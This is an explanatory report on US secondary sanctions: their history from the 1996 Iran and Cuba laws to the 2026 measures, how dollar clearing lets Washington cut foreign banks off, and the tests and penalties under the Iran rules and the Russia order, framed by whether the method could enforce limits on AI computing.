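# Secondary sanctions: how the United States penalises foreign firms for dealing with its targets, and whether the method could enforce limits on AI computing

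## What are secondary sanctions, and how did the United States come to use them?

Secondary sanctions are penalties that a state imposes on foreigners for dealing with a target it has sanctioned, even if the deal has no link to that state. They supplement primary sanctions, which bind the state's own people and firms and any transaction linked to that state. The United States has used secondary sanctions against the trading partners of Iran, North Korea, Russia, Syria and Cuba. The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the US Treasury, is mainly responsible for them. The usual penalty is some loss of access to American banks, goods or customers, so a foreign company has to weigh its business with the target against its business with the United States. *Sanctions by the Numbers* (2021), a survey by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes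 this as a choice of one or the other, "but not both".

### One sale, paid for in two ways

Suppose a Turkish manufacturer sells machine tools to a car factory in Iran. The machines contain no American parts, and Turkish law allows the sale. The factory pays in dollars, and the payment passes through a bank in New York.

US law forbids "US persons" to trade with Iran. The term covers American citizens and permanent residents, companies organised under US law and their foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States, including the New York branch of a foreign bank. The Turkish manufacturer is not a US person, but its payment has involved an American bank in a sale to Iran. According to OFAC's *Frequently Asked Questions Relating to the Lifting of Certain U.S. Sanctions* (2016), foreigners may not knowingly cause goods or services to go from the United States to Iran, and "knowingly"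 includes what a person should have known. The manufacturer can therefore break US law without leaving Turkey. OFAC can seek civil penalties, and the Department of Justice can prosecute.

The US link, which lawyers call a nexus, exposes the manufacturer here. It can arise from any of the following: a US person who takes part in the deal, American goods in the shipment or an American bank in the chain of payment.

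If the factory instead pays in Turkish lira, through banks that keep the whole transfer outside the United States, no American touches the goods or the money. The manufacturer has broken no US law, yet Washington can still penalise it. US law authorises sanctions on outsiders who do business in certain Iranian sectors, including the car industry, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Sanctions on Iran* (2026). The State Department or the Treasury can choose the penalty. According to CNAS, the options range from measures such as refusing export licences or barring loans from American banks to, in the worst case, putting the manufacturer itself on the main US sanctions list.

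A foreign firm would not escape secondary sanctions by switching to another currency. In The Dispatch's *What are Secondary Sanctions?*, Richard Goldberg, a National Security Council official in the first Trump administration, calls the measures "currency agnostic", meaning that a seller paid in cash or by barter is just as exposed. The type of goods can matter more, since OFAC makes exceptions for food, medicine and medical devices.

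Specialists define secondary sanctions differently, as the Atlantic Council (2019), another Washington think tank, acknowledged before offering its own definition. The main disagreement is over "material support". Many US programmes allow OFAC to sanction anyone who gives material support to a listed person, and some writers count those cases as secondary sanctions. CNAS excludes them, reasoning that they usually involve people who took a direct part in the wrongdoing or helped to hide it, while true secondary sanctions reach ordinary commerce between unrelated parties. CNAS's totals are therefore lower than they would be under a broader definition.

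### Why penalise trade that breaks no law?

A ban that binds only Americans leaves everyone else free to take over the business. If an American toolmaker has to stop supplying an Iranian factory and a Turkish toolmaker replaces it, the factory loses little and the American firm loses a sale. The Dispatch describes how whole countries can likewise offset primary sanctions by offering themselves as alternative buyers and sellers. Secondary sanctions are meant to prevent this. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Economic Sanctions* (2026) gives their aim as restricting the target's access to third-party resources that it could use to evade the sanctions or reduce their cost.

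Secondary sanctions therefore matter most when other governments have declined to join an embargo, because more trade is left to deter. According to CNAS, Washington had made little use of its secondary sanctions over North Korea by 2021 partly because United Nations measures had already removed most of that country's ordinary commerce.

### The list and the emergency law

OFAC's main instrument is the Specially Designated Nationals List, or SDN List. When OFAC adds a person or company, any property they have within US jurisdiction is frozen, and US persons generally may not deal with them. Some entries also carry a warning that foreigners who deal with the listed person risk secondary sanctions. CNAS found more than 2,000 such entries in 2021, of which 68 percent came under Iran-related authorities and 22 percent concerned North Korea.

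A foreign company can thus end up on the same list as the customer it served. The freeze may cost it nothing. Katzman (2022), in *Iran Sanctions*, a survey for Congress, thought it likely that the companies penalised over Iranian energy had no financial presence in the United States. Such a company is harmed instead by being barred from doing business with Americans.

Most sanctions programmes rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, which Casey and Rennack place at the centre of the modern sanctions system in *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (2024). To use it, the president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. He can then restrict a wide range of transactions by executive order, without a new vote in Congress. The emergency lapses after a year unless he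 renews it, but renewal is routine. Katzman notes that presidents had renewed the Iran emergency every March since 1995. In February 2026, however, the Supreme Court ruled that presidents may not use IEEPA to impose tariffs.

Congress also passes its own sanctions laws. Under some of these, the president must penalise certain conduct, but he can usually waive the penalty if he finds that the national interest requires it.

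### Cuba and Iran, 1996

The first secondary sanctions on Iran were a response to the problem that foreign companies could replace American ones. In May 1995 President Bill Clinton banned American trade with Iran and investment there. Late that year Iran opened its oil and gas fields to foreign companies, under contracts that repaid their investment out of production. The ban kept American companies from taking part, so the contracts were open only to their foreign competitors.

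Congress responded with the Iran and Libya Sanctions Act of August 1996, now called the Iran Sanctions Act. It required the president to impose at least two of six listed penalties on any company that invested more than a set amount in Iran's energy sector in one year. The threshold was $40 million at first and soon fell to $20 million. The act did not cover purchases of Iranian crude oil.

A few months earlier Congress had passed the Helms-Burton Act on Cuba. It allowed American nationals whose property the Cuban government had confiscated to sue foreign companies that used it, and it barred those companies' executives from the United States. Together, the two acts exposed foreign companies to penalties or lawsuits in the United States for business that was lawful where it was done, which angered European governments.

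According to CNAS, the United States did not enforce the act against anyone until 2010. In 1998 the Clinton administration waived the Iran penalties for Total of France, Gazprom of Russia and Petronas of Malaysia, which had invested in an Iranian project.

### From oil investors to banks, 2010 to 2012

By 2010 the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme had given Congress a stronger motive. The Comprehensive Iran Sanctions, Accountability, and Divestment Act of that year extended sanctions to companies that sold Iran gasoline. Its more important provision stopped American banks from opening new correspondent accounts for foreign banks that had handled transactions for the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the Iranian military force. A correspondent account is one that a bank holds at another bank to make payments in a currency or country it cannot access directly. An oil company with no American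 business might ignore the 1996 act, but it still needed a bank, and few international banks could do without their dollar accounts.

The State Department imposed its first penalties under the strengthened law in 2010, on a Swiss-based subsidiary of Iran's national oil company. That subsidiary was already under primary sanctions. In 2011 the United States penalised seven companies, including Venezuela's state oil company. CNAS treats these penalties as the first secondary sanctions on businesses that were not already under primary sanctions.

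The United States next targeted Iran's oil exports. Under a defence law signed on 31 December 2011, any foreign bank that carried out a "significant financial transaction" with Iran's central bank could lose its US accounts or face strict limits on them. The central bank held accounts around the world to collect payment for oil. To encourage governments to buy less Iranian oil, the law exempted the banks of any country that "significantly reduced" its purchases in each 180-day period. The law did not define a significant reduction, but several senators wrote to the Treasury Secretary proposing 18 percent. Japan, ten European Union members, China and India all received exemptions during 2012.

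An executive order of July 2012 then extended the penalties, which had at first applied to investors in oilfields, to the purchase of Iranian oil itself. From February 2013 a further rule required the proceeds of exempted sales to stay in the buyer's country, where Iran could spend them only on that country's products.

### Relief and reversal, 2016 to 2018

In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States and other powers to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions, and many experts credit the sanctions with helping to bring about the agreement. The relief took effect on 16 January 2016. The United States waived or revoked most of its nuclear-related secondary sanctions, including those on the car industry, and removed more than 400 names from its lists, but it kept its own trade embargo on Iran.

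The Turkish manufacturer could therefore sell its machines for lira without risking a penalty, provided that the sale involved none of the more than 200 Iran-related names still on the SDN List. Payment through New York would still have been unlawful.

On 8 May 2018 President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement, and by November all the suspended sanctions were back in force. The European Union had imposed its own oil embargo in 2012, but in 2018 European governments opposed the American decision, so the United States had to use secondary sanctions in place of their cooperation. CNAS counted 25 uses of secondary sanctions in all the years before Trump took office, then two in 2018, 13 in 2019 and 78 in 2020.

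### North Korea and Russia

Meanwhile, Congress was applying the method to other countries. A February 2016 law authorised secondary sanctions over trade with North Korea. The Countering America's Adversaries Through Sanctions Act strengthened them in August 2017, and an executive order the following month threatened foreign banks with sanctions if they handled significant North Korean trade.

The August 2017 act also covered Russia, in response to Russian interference in the 2016 US presidential election. It made secondary sanctions mandatory for investment in certain Russian oil projects and for significant dealings with Russia's defence and intelligence sectors, but left penalties over energy pipelines to the president's discretion. Russia was a much larger trading economy than Iran or North Korea, and CNAS suggested in 2021 that the size of the Russian and Chinese economies might discourage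 Washington from going much further against either.

The full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 changed that calculation. On 22 December 2023 President Joe Biden signed an order aimed at foreign banks that served Russia's "military-industrial base". A bank that handled a significant transaction for that sector could lose its US correspondent accounts or have its American assets frozen, even if the transaction had no link to the United States. OFAC records the loss of correspondent accounts on its CAPTA List. In June 2024 OFAC widened its definition of the military-industrial base to include essentially everyone it had already sanctioned under its main Russia programme, reasoning that the Kremlin had turned the whole economy towards the war.

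GIS Reports' *Secondary sanctions may imperil U.S. financial leadership* calls the order unprecedented, which is true of its breadth, but the laws of 2010 and 2011 had already used the same threat against banks that dealt with Iran. The order was new in applying the threat to banks in China, India and Turkey, whose governments had kept up a large and lawful trade with Russia.

### The measures of 2026

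The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026. After a preliminary peace accord collapsed in July, the Trump administration announced Operation Economic Outcast, a campaign to cut off Iran's remaining sources of income. Its targets have included several foreign banks. OFAC has also strengthened secondary sanctions on foreigners who work in Iran's shipping, aviation, gold, digital-asset and technology sectors, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2026). The firm reports an OFAC warning that a shipowner could be penalised even for a charitable donation made to secure safe passage through the Strait of Hormuz. The United States has also revived secondary sanctions over Cuba. Holland & Knight's *New Cuba Sanctions, OFAC Targets Iranian Shadow Banking And Chinese Oil Terminal* (2026) describes an executive order, issued around the start of May, that includes secondary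 measures against foreign banks.

On 18 September Trump signed the Lindsey O. Graham Sanctioning Russia and Iran Act, which extends the Iran Sanctions Act of 1996 to 2031. It also allows the president to impose tariffs of up to 100 percent on major importers of Russian energy, including India, Japan and some EU countries (Ruthven, 2026, *Trump signs Lindsey Graham Russia-Iran sanctions bill into law*). Such a duty, called a secondary tariff, applies to a country's exports to the United States, including those of companies that have never bought Russian oil. In the Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2026), the White House welcomed the higher costs for those still doing business with Russian entities and the president's full discretion to waive the measures.

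The United States also restricts foreign access to the advanced chips that train and run AI models. It is an open question whether secondary sanctions could make foreign companies comply with limits on AI computing.

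## Why does dollar clearing give Washington power over foreign banks?

Foreign banks generally hold their dollars in accounts at American banks. When a customer of one foreign bank pays a customer of another in dollars, the money moves between accounts in the United States, even if both customers are abroad. Bankers call this dollar clearing. Because of it, the US government can apply American law to the payment and can punish a foreign bank by ordering American banks to close its accounts.

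### A payment from Turkey to South Korea

Suppose a Turkish importer owes a Korean supplier $1 million for electronic parts. The importer uses a bank in Istanbul and the supplier uses a bank in Seoul. Neither bank has an account at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, so each keeps dollars in a correspondent account at a large American bank. The Istanbul bank uses Citibank and the Seoul bank uses JPMorgan Chase. The payment then takes six steps:

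1. The Istanbul bank deducts $1 million from the importer's account. It sends Citibank a payment message over the Swift network, naming the importer, the supplier and the supplier's bank.
2. Citibank screens the message. Its software compares the names with the SDN List and other sanctions lists. If a name matches, Citibank has to reject the payment or freeze the money.
3. If nothing matches, Citibank deducts $1 million from the Istanbul bank's account.
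4. Citibank pays $1 million to JPMorgan Chase through Fedwire or CHIPS, the two American systems for large payments.
5. JPMorgan Chase does its own screening, adds $1 million to the Seoul bank's account and notifies the Seoul bank over Swift.
6. The Seoul bank adds $1 million to the supplier's account.

The Istanbul bank now has $1 million less at Citibank, and the Seoul bank has $1 million more at JPMorgan Chase. The dollars have stayed in the United States. The Becker Friedman Institute, a research centre at the University of Chicago, gives the example of a sale of Belarusian fertiliser to Azerbaijan, in which the payment follows the same route.

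Fedwire and CHIPS handle step 4 differently. The Federal Reserve runs Fedwire and settles each payment separately by moving money between the banks' accounts at the Federal Reserve. The transfer is final immediately. CHIPS belongs to The Clearing House, a company owned by large banks. CHIPS continuously matches payments and offsets them against each other, as PYMNTS's *CHIPS Payment System Gained 9% in Average Daily Value in 2025* explains. If Citibank owes JPMorgan Chase $1 million and JPMorgan Chase owes Citibank $900,000, only the $100,000 difference has to move.

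If the Istanbul and Seoul banks both used Citibank, step 4 would be unnecessary, because Citibank could move the money between their accounts on its own books. The payment would still pass through an American bank.

The screening in step 2 depends on what the message contains. The "travel rule", which the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Correspondent Banking and “De-Risking” Issues* describes as a central US requirement for wire transfers, makes banks pass the payer's and payee's details along the chain. But a sanctioned buyer can pay through a front company that is on no list, and the software will not flag the payment. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury's anti-money-laundering bureau, estimates in its *Proposal of Special Measure Regarding Banque Misr UAE* (2026) that about $9 billion of potential Iranian "shadow banking" passed through US correspondent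 accounts in 2024.

### Swift carries messages, and clearing moves money

Swift is a messaging network, though many accounts of sanctions treat it as the system that moves the world's money. The monetary blog Moneyness compares it to WhatsApp for bankers, because a payment consists of changes to several banks' databases and Swift carries the instructions to make them. In the Turkish example, Swift is involved in steps 1 and 5, but the money moves on the books of the banks and the Federal Reserve.

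Losing Swift and losing a correspondent account are therefore different penalties. A bank cut off from Swift still owns its dollars at Citibank and could, in principle, send instructions through a slower secure channel. If it loses its correspondent account, it can still send messages but has no dollar balance to pay from.

Different governments also control Swift and dollar clearing. Swift is a cooperative based in Belgium, so it must follow EU law. The European Union had Iranian banks disconnected in 2012 and some Russian banks in 2022 (Voronoi, *Charted*, 2026). The United States can press for a disconnection, but it has direct authority over the American banks that clear dollars.

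### How much of the world's business uses dollars

The Turkish importer and the Korean supplier chose dollars because most exporters outside Europe do. *The International Role of the U.S. Dollar* (Bertaut, von Beschwitz and Curcuru, 2025) puts the dollar's average share of export invoicing from 1999 to 2019 at 74 percent for Asia and the Pacific, 96 percent for the Americas and 79 percent for other regions outside Europe. In Europe the euro led with 66 percent. No comprehensive series tracks invoicing from year to year, so these averages are a rough guide to the present.

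Currency trading is even more concentrated, with the dollar on one side of 89 percent of all trades in April 2025, according to the Bank for International Settlements survey *Global FX trading hits $9.6 trillion per day in April 2025* (2025). One reason is that dealers often exchange smaller currencies through the dollar. A bank that needs to turn lira into won will usually sell the lira for dollars and then the dollars for won. A deal between two companies can therefore cause a dollar payment even if the invoice is in another currency.

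The dollar's share of payments is smaller, at about half. Swift's *Global Currency Tracker* (2026) puts it at 50.73 percent of the value of payments sent over the network in May 2026, or 59.10 percent excluding payments within the eurozone. In trade finance, which includes letters of credit, the share was 82.5 percent. The payment share varies from month to month. It was 52.09 percent in August, according to Voronoi's chart, and 49.63 percent in September, the lowest since February, according to the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ's *Доля доллара в расчетах через SWIFT в сентябре опустилась до 49,63%* (2026). Swift warns that its figures miss payment instructions that banks exchange by other means.

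A small number of institutions handle the clearing. CHIPS had 42 direct participants in early 2026, down from 52 in 2011, according to The Clearing House's *CHIPS Network Volume and Value Statistics* (2026). It settled an average of $2.01 trillion a day in 2025 and $2.21 trillion a day in the first four months of 2026. Fedwire is open to thousands of institutions with accounts at the Federal Reserve and settles more than $4.7 trillion a day, according to a 2025 announcement by Federal Reserve Financial Services. These totals show how much money passes through systems that American authorities supervise, but not how many dollars foreigners send each other, because they include a great deal of domestic business and securities trading.

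Some large foreign banks take part in these systems through their own New York branches. This saves them from relying on a competitor, but the branch, as a US person, must obey primary sanctions.

### When the payment itself breaks US law

A foreign bank that knowingly sends a sanctioned party's payment through New York breaks US law. Dollar clearing therefore brings foreign banks under primary sanctions, as it did the Turkish manufacturer that took dollars from Iran.

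BNP Paribas, France's largest bank, paid the largest penalty for this. In June 2014 it agreed to plead guilty to violating American sanctions on Sudan, Iran and Cuba, and to pay about $8.97 billion. US prosecutors said that between 2004 and 2012 it had moved more than $8.8 billion through the American financial system for sanctioned clients, most of them Sudanese. Much of this business was lawful in Europe. But the bank's staff left the clients' names out of payment messages and routed Sudanese money through a series of intermediary banks, so that screening in New York would find nothing. New York State's banking regulator also barred the parts of BNP Paribas most involved from clearing dollars through the New York branch for a year.

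The case against British Arab Commercial Bank rested on a much weaker American link. The London bank had no offices in the United States. It served Sudanese clients from a dollar account at another non-US bank, and the clients' own payments never reached an American bank. But British Arab Commercial Bank topped up the account with large transfers from banks in Europe, which obtained the dollars through the United States. OFAC counted 72 such transfers between 2010 and 2014, worth $190.7 million, and treated them as violations of its Sudan sanctions.

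In 2019 the bank settled for $4 million, an amount OFAC had reduced because of the bank's finances. An American bank that screened one of the transfers would probably have seen only one foreign bank sending dollars to another. Under OFAC's reasoning, a bank can come under US law because of where it got its dollars, even if it pays them out entirely abroad. No court tested that reasoning, because the bank settled.

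### When the payment has no American link

If British Arab Commercial Bank had served its Sudanese clients entirely in euros, through banks in Europe, OFAC could not have brought this case. Secondary sanctions are designed for payments that bypass US banks. Under the December 2023 order on Russia, for instance, a Chinese bank can lose its US accounts for handling a significant yuan payment to a Russian arms maker.

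The US government gives its order to Citibank or JPMorgan Chase, which must obey it. Because the order concerns an account in New York, the government needs no authority over the yuan payment. The Chinese bank has broken no American law and pays no fine, but it loses the use of that account.

Section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, an anti-money-laundering provision, gives the Treasury a similar power to ban correspondent accounts for a foreign bank that it finds to be of "primary money laundering concern". In September 2026, FinCEN proposed such a ban for the five branches of Banque Misr, an Egyptian state-owned bank, in the United Arab Emirates. It had found 103 suspected front companies that moved about $1.8 billion for Iran through the branches between January 2024 and June 2026. This money passed through dollar accounts, so the case is not a pure example of a secondary sanction,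 but the proposal sets out how correspondent accounts are closed.

The branches have about $6 billion in assets and hold three correspondent accounts at American banks. Under the proposal, American banks would have to close those accounts. They would also have to take reasonable steps to stop the branches from using another foreign bank's account, for example by adding the branches' name to their screening software. And they would have to notify any foreign bank known to serve the branches that it must not let them use its US account. The model notice includes a warning that the American bank may otherwise close that account too, so even a bank in Dubai or Cairo with no interest in American policy towards Iran would have a reason to comply, to protect its own dollar business.

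Merely proposing to ban a bank from dollar clearing can do it great damage. *The Dollar and the United States' Exorbitant Power to Sanction* (Zoffer, 2019) describes the case of Banco Delta Asia, a bank in Macau that the Treasury accused in September 2005 of serving North Korea. Within days, customers withdrew 34 percent of its deposits. American banks soon stopped dealing with it, and it went into receivership. The Treasury didn't finalise the ban until March 2007. In February 2018 ABLV, a Latvian bank, failed within days of a similar proposal.

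Zoffer concludes that a bank cannot survive without access to dollars, but both of his examples are fairly small banks whose depositors panicked. They are a poor guide to what happens to a large bank with loyal domestic customers or government support.

### What sanctioned banks actually lose

*Financial Sanctions and the Global Payments Network* (Matvos and Neiman, 2026) examines banks in many countries. It combines licensed data, in which banks list their correspondents by currency and country, with the sanctions lists of the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom from 2021 onwards. The number of banks on these lists rose sharply over this period, mainly because of Russia. Some banks remained unsanctioned even in Russia, so Matvos and Neiman could compare sanctioned banks with others in the same country. This helps to separate the effect of the sanctions from that of a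 war or recession, which might cause all of a country's banks to lose some correspondents.

Among banks in emerging and developing economies that list any correspondent banks, 90 percent have one for dollars, 88 percent for euros, 62 percent for pounds and 34 percent for yuan. Chains of dollar or euro correspondents can connect four to five times as many pairs of banks across borders as chains of yuan correspondents. The dollar and euro chains are also shorter, averaging about three links compared with nearly four for yuan.

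The dollar network depends heavily on a few banks. The economists measured this with PageRank, which scores each bank by how likely a random path through the network is to reach it. The top ten banks have 77 percent of the total score in the dollar network, compared with 51 percent for the euro and 52 percent for the yuan. An order to the ten leading dollar banks would therefore remove most of the useful routes.

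Sanctioned banks lost much of their access, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the study. The figures below cover banks that listed at least one correspondent in any currency.

| Currency | Share with a correspondent before sanctions | Share with a correspondent after sanctions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Dollar | 87% | 28% |
| Euro | 85% | 22% |
| Pound | 53% | 9% |

The access that remained was worse. The typical combined PageRank score of a bank's dollar correspondents fell from about 12 percent before the sanctions to about 3 percent afterwards, because the large American banks had left. Sanctioned banks that could still make dollar payments typically needed about a third more links to reach banks in their country's five main trading partners.

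Banks under American sanctions lost dollar correspondents in Europe and Asia as well as in the United States. They also lost yuan correspondents and, to a smaller extent, rouble correspondents, although the United States does not control payments in either currency. A likely explanation is that a Chinese bank that provides yuan accounts to a sanctioned Russian bank has dollar accounts of its own, which Washington could close. But the data do not include the reasons these relationships ended.

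The study has other limits as evidence about secondary sanctions. Most of the sanctioned banks were Russian banks that Washington had targeted directly, and few had lost access for serving another target. The three governments often sanctioned the same banks, so American pressure cannot explain all the losses of euro and pound correspondents. The data show whether a relationship exists but not how much money passes through it. A sanctioned bank also has good reason not to list its remaining correspondents.

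### Unsanctioned banks in the same country

When sanctions hit some of a country's banks, the others can lose access to foreign currency too. Matvos and Neiman found this in Belarus, Kyrgyzstan, Myanmar and Russia, the four countries where sanctions expanded most. Banks there that weren't sanctioned lost dollar, euro and pound connections, especially direct ones, instead of taking over the sanctioned banks' dollar business. The economists attribute this to "de-risking", in which correspondent banks withdraw from a whole country because they fear secondary sanctions or later listings, or find the checks too expensive.

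If sanctions also damage unsanctioned banks through de-risking, the gap between sanctioned and unsanctioned banks understates the total loss.

The unsanctioned banks turned to other currencies, especially the yuan. In 2021 the dollar or the euro offered banks in Belarus the shortest route to more than 80 percent of foreign financial institutions, and the yuan almost never did. By 2025 the dollar and the euro together offered the shortest route to fewer than half. The yuan's share was about 20 percent, more than the dollar's alone. The shift remained even after the economists allowed for changes in trade with China. Outside the four countries, the yuan's share rose by only about one percentage point.

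### What a bank can still do after it is cut off

A bank that has lost its US accounts can continue its domestic business, because lending and taking deposits in local currency do not require a correspondent in New York. It can also make foreign payments in other currencies if it can find correspondents for them. FinCEN noted that its proposal would still allow Banque Misr's Emirati branches to do legitimate business in non-dollar currencies, as long as no American financial institution was involved. PBS reported that Egypt's central bank sought to calm the public by saying the measure applied only to those branches' dollar transfers.

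Dollar payments often remain possible too, through a longer chain of banks. If the Istanbul bank lost its account at Citibank, it could open a dollar account at a bank in a third country, which might settle the Korean payment on its own books or pass it to another bank outside the United States. The Becker Friedman Institute notes that each extra bank charges for processing and makes its own compliance checks, and that money has to sit in accounts along the way. It adds that without the Federal Reserve to settle the payment, each bank also risks the next one failing before it pays.

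Such a chain can also bring the banks in it back under US law. If one of them tops up its dollars through New York, OFAC could make the same argument it made against British Arab Commercial Bank. If the Istanbul bank is also on the SDN List, an American bank that recognises its name in a payment has to freeze the money. The third-country bank might also lose its own US accounts for helping.

The importer can work around this more easily than its bank can. It can move to another Turkish bank that still has a dollar account, or ask the Korean supplier to accept yuan or euros. The Istanbul bank would then lose both the payment and the customer.

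## What conduct brings a penalty, and what are the penalties?

If the Istanbul bank opened a lira account for an Iranian bank on the SDN List, it could lose its account at Citibank without breaking any US law. Under the US rules on Iran, the Treasury would first have to find that the Istanbul bank was a "foreign financial institution", that it had dealt with a party or trade named in the rules, that it knew or should have known this and, in most cases, that the dealing was "significant". The Russia order of December 2023 has no knowledge test, and even a minor service can bring a penalty under it.

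### Foreign banks that deal with Iran

The *Iranian Financial Sanctions Regulations* (2012), published in the eCFR, the US government's online code of federal rules, define a foreign financial institution broadly. The term includes banks, money transmitters, securities brokers, exchanges, clearing houses, employee benefit plans and dealers in precious metals, along with their holding companies and subsidiaries, but excludes a few international lenders. A bank can also lose its accounts because of what its parent bank did.

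Other provisions cover ordinary companies, such as the Turkish toolmaker. For example, an order of July 2012, described in OFAC's *Release of Iran Executive Order* (2012), let the Treasury freeze the US property of anyone who gave material support to Iran's national oil company or central bank.

Congress and successive presidents added to the list of forbidden dealings over time. A foreign bank now risks its US accounts if it knowingly does any of the following:

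- helps Iran to acquire weapons of mass destruction or to support terrorism, or assists people under United Nations sanctions on Iran;
- carries out significant transactions for the Revolutionary Guard, or for anyone OFAC has listed over Iranian weapons programmes or terrorism;
- carries out significant transactions with Iran's central bank or a listed Iranian bank;
- handles significant payments for Iranian oil or petrochemicals, or for the national oil company;
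- handles significant payments connected with Iran's iron, steel, aluminium or copper trade, if they took place on or after 8 May 2019.

The first item omits the word "significant", so even a small payment is enough. The regulations add that the first two items cover conduct "in any location or currency". Just keeping an account for the central bank or a listed Iranian bank counts as a transaction with that bank.

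As under the primary sanctions on Iran, "knowingly" includes what a bank should have known, so a bank that ignored obvious warning signs cannot use ignorance as a defence.

Under the regulations, the Treasury "will" impose a penalty for business with the Revolutionary Guard, the central bank or a listed Iranian bank once it has made a finding. For oil and metals, it "may" impose one. The Treasury has discretion even where the word is "will", because no penalty follows until it decides to make a finding.

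### What makes a transaction "significant"

The regulations set no general threshold. The Treasury may consider "the totality of the facts and circumstances", including some or all of these factors:

- **Size, number and frequency:** how large the transactions are, how often they occur, and whether they are increasing.
- **Nature:** their type, complexity and commercial purpose.
- **Awareness and pattern:** whether managers approved them or only clerks handled them, and whether they belong to a business strategy.
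- **Proximity:** whether the sanctioned party is a direct customer or stands further down a chain.
- **Impact:** how much the sanctioned party gains, and whether the money helps weapons programmes, terrorism, repression or oil revenue. Humanitarian purposes also count here.
- **Deception:** whether anyone tried to hide the parties or the purpose.
- **The central bank's role:** whether, for example, the foreign bank only holds Iranian reserves passively or receives repayment of development aid.
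- **Anything else** the Treasury considers relevant.

A standing account that an Istanbul bank's directors approved to win Iranian business would weigh far more than a single transfer that a clerk there processed for a customer's distant supplier, even if the sums were similar.

The regulations set a fixed threshold only for sales of refined fuel to the national oil company, which escape the oil provision if they are worth less than $1 million each and less than $5 million in total over twelve months. Otherwise, a bank has to guess whether a transaction is significant. OFAC has traditionally been very reluctant to say in advance which types of transaction are significant, according to the *OFAC general note on counterfactual secondary sanctions and derivative designation safe harbors*, a specialist commentary. But OFAC has become more willing to reassure foreigners about dealings that it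 would allow an American to conduct.

### The Russia order

Executive Order 14114, issued in December 2023, added a section on foreign banks to the main Russia sanctions order of 2021. Under this section, a bank can face a penalty for significant transactions on behalf of people whom OFAC has listed for working in certain Russian sectors, such as defence, technology and manufacturing. It can also face one if it carried out a significant transaction, "or provided any service", involving Russia's military-industrial base.

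Biden's order, *Taking Additional Steps With Respect to the Russian Federation's Harmful Activities* (2023), does not contain the word "knowingly". The law firm Akin Gump, in *New Executive Order Authorizes the Imposition of Secondary Sanctions* (2024), calls this strict liability, meaning that a bank can be liable whatever it knew. The omission is consistent with the White House's statement, in *Biden Administration Expands U.S. Sanctions Authorities to Target Financial Facilitators* (2023), that Russia was using "both witting and unwitting financial intermediaries".

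Ignorance may still help a bank in practice. According to Akin Gump, OFAC defines a significant transaction here much as it does in other programmes, and under the Iran rules one factor is whether managers were involved. But the phrase "any service" is not limited to significant services. On the wording alone, a bank that unknowingly provided one minor service to a Russian arms maker would be exposed to sanctions.

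At first the military-industrial base meant five sectors of the Russian economy: technology, defence, construction, aerospace and manufacturing. It could also include people who helped supply Russia with listed critical goods, such as machine tools and materials for making semiconductors. Many sanctioned Russians fell outside this definition. Akin Gump pointed out in January 2024 that the order's provision on sanctioned people omitted those sanctioned for work in financial services, electronics, shipping or mining, among other fields.

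OFAC (2024) closed this gap on 12 June 2024 by adopting a wider definition that included the large Russian banks on the SDN List. A Chinese or Turkish bank that kept an account for one of them now risked secondary sanctions, even if none of the payments concerned weapons. OFAC did this by revising its guidance, without a new executive order.

The accompanying advisory gives examples of banks that OFAC regards as high-risk. One is a small bank in a country that trades heavily with Russia, with many customers in microelectronics and accounts at several listed Russian banks to settle trade in local currency. Another is a medium-sized bank that opens an office in Russia and advertises there after its competitors have withdrawn. The advisory treats small transfers to relatives in Russia as low-risk, including those sent through Russian banks that OFAC later listed.

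OFAC exempted business that it allowed Americans to do, including certain trade in food, medicine, energy and telecommunications. The table compares the two sets of rules.

| | Iran rules | Russia order since June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms covered | Banks and most other financial firms | The same, with insurers and credit card operators added |
| Dealings | Named Iranian parties and trades | Russia's military-industrial base, including everyone frozen under the main Russia order |
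| Knowledge | Knew or should have known | Not required |
| Significance | Required except for weapons, terrorism and UN-sanctioned parties | Required for transactions but not for "any service" |
| Penalty | Conditions on US accounts, or closure | Conditions, closure or a full freeze |
| After a finding | Mandatory in some cases | Always optional |

### The financial penalties, from mildest to most severe

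**Private warning.** Treasury officials generally contact a foreign bank about its dealings before they act, according to OFAC's published answers on Iran. Between July 2010 and the summer of 2012, they briefed more than 120 banks and regulators in over 60 countries on the new Iran law and shared specific concerns with some of them. *OFAC Iran FAQ 207*, a copy of an official answer with a commentator's notes, records the Treasury's claim that the "overwhelming majority" changed their practices, some by closing accounts they held with listed Iranian banks. The Treasury names none of them, so outsiders cannot check the claim. If it is right, most of the effect came before any formal penalty.

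**Public alert.** OFAC can also warn a whole industry. In April 2026 it published an alert on the sanctions risk of dealing with "teapots", small independent refineries that buy Iranian oil (OFAC, *Counter Terrorism Designation; Iran-related Designations*, 2026). The secondary sanctions warnings on the SDN List serve the same purpose. An alert does not close any accounts, but a bank that ignores one will find it harder to argue that it could not have known the risk.

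**Conditions on an account.** The Treasury can let a foreign bank keep its US correspondent account but limit its use. The Iran regulations give five examples:

- a ban or limit on trade finance;
- a restriction to certain payments, such as personal remittances;
- a cap on the value or volume of payments;
- a requirement that the American bank approve every payment in advance;
- a ban or limit on currency exchange.

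The conditions also apply to payable-through accounts, a type of correspondent account that the foreign bank's own customers can use directly. OFAC publishes the bank's name and the conditions on its CAPTA List.

**Closure.** The Treasury can instead order American banks to close the accounts and open no new ones, which also puts the foreign bank on the CAPTA List. Under the Iran regulations, the American banks have ten days to wind up an account. They may send the remaining balance to the foreign bank's account outside the United States, so the foreign bank keeps its money. Closure alone does not oblige American banks to reject payments in which the foreign bank takes part. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Expands US Extraterritorial Sanctions on Iran's Petroleum Sales* noted this about the first two banks to be cut off, but warned that regulators would expect extra checks.

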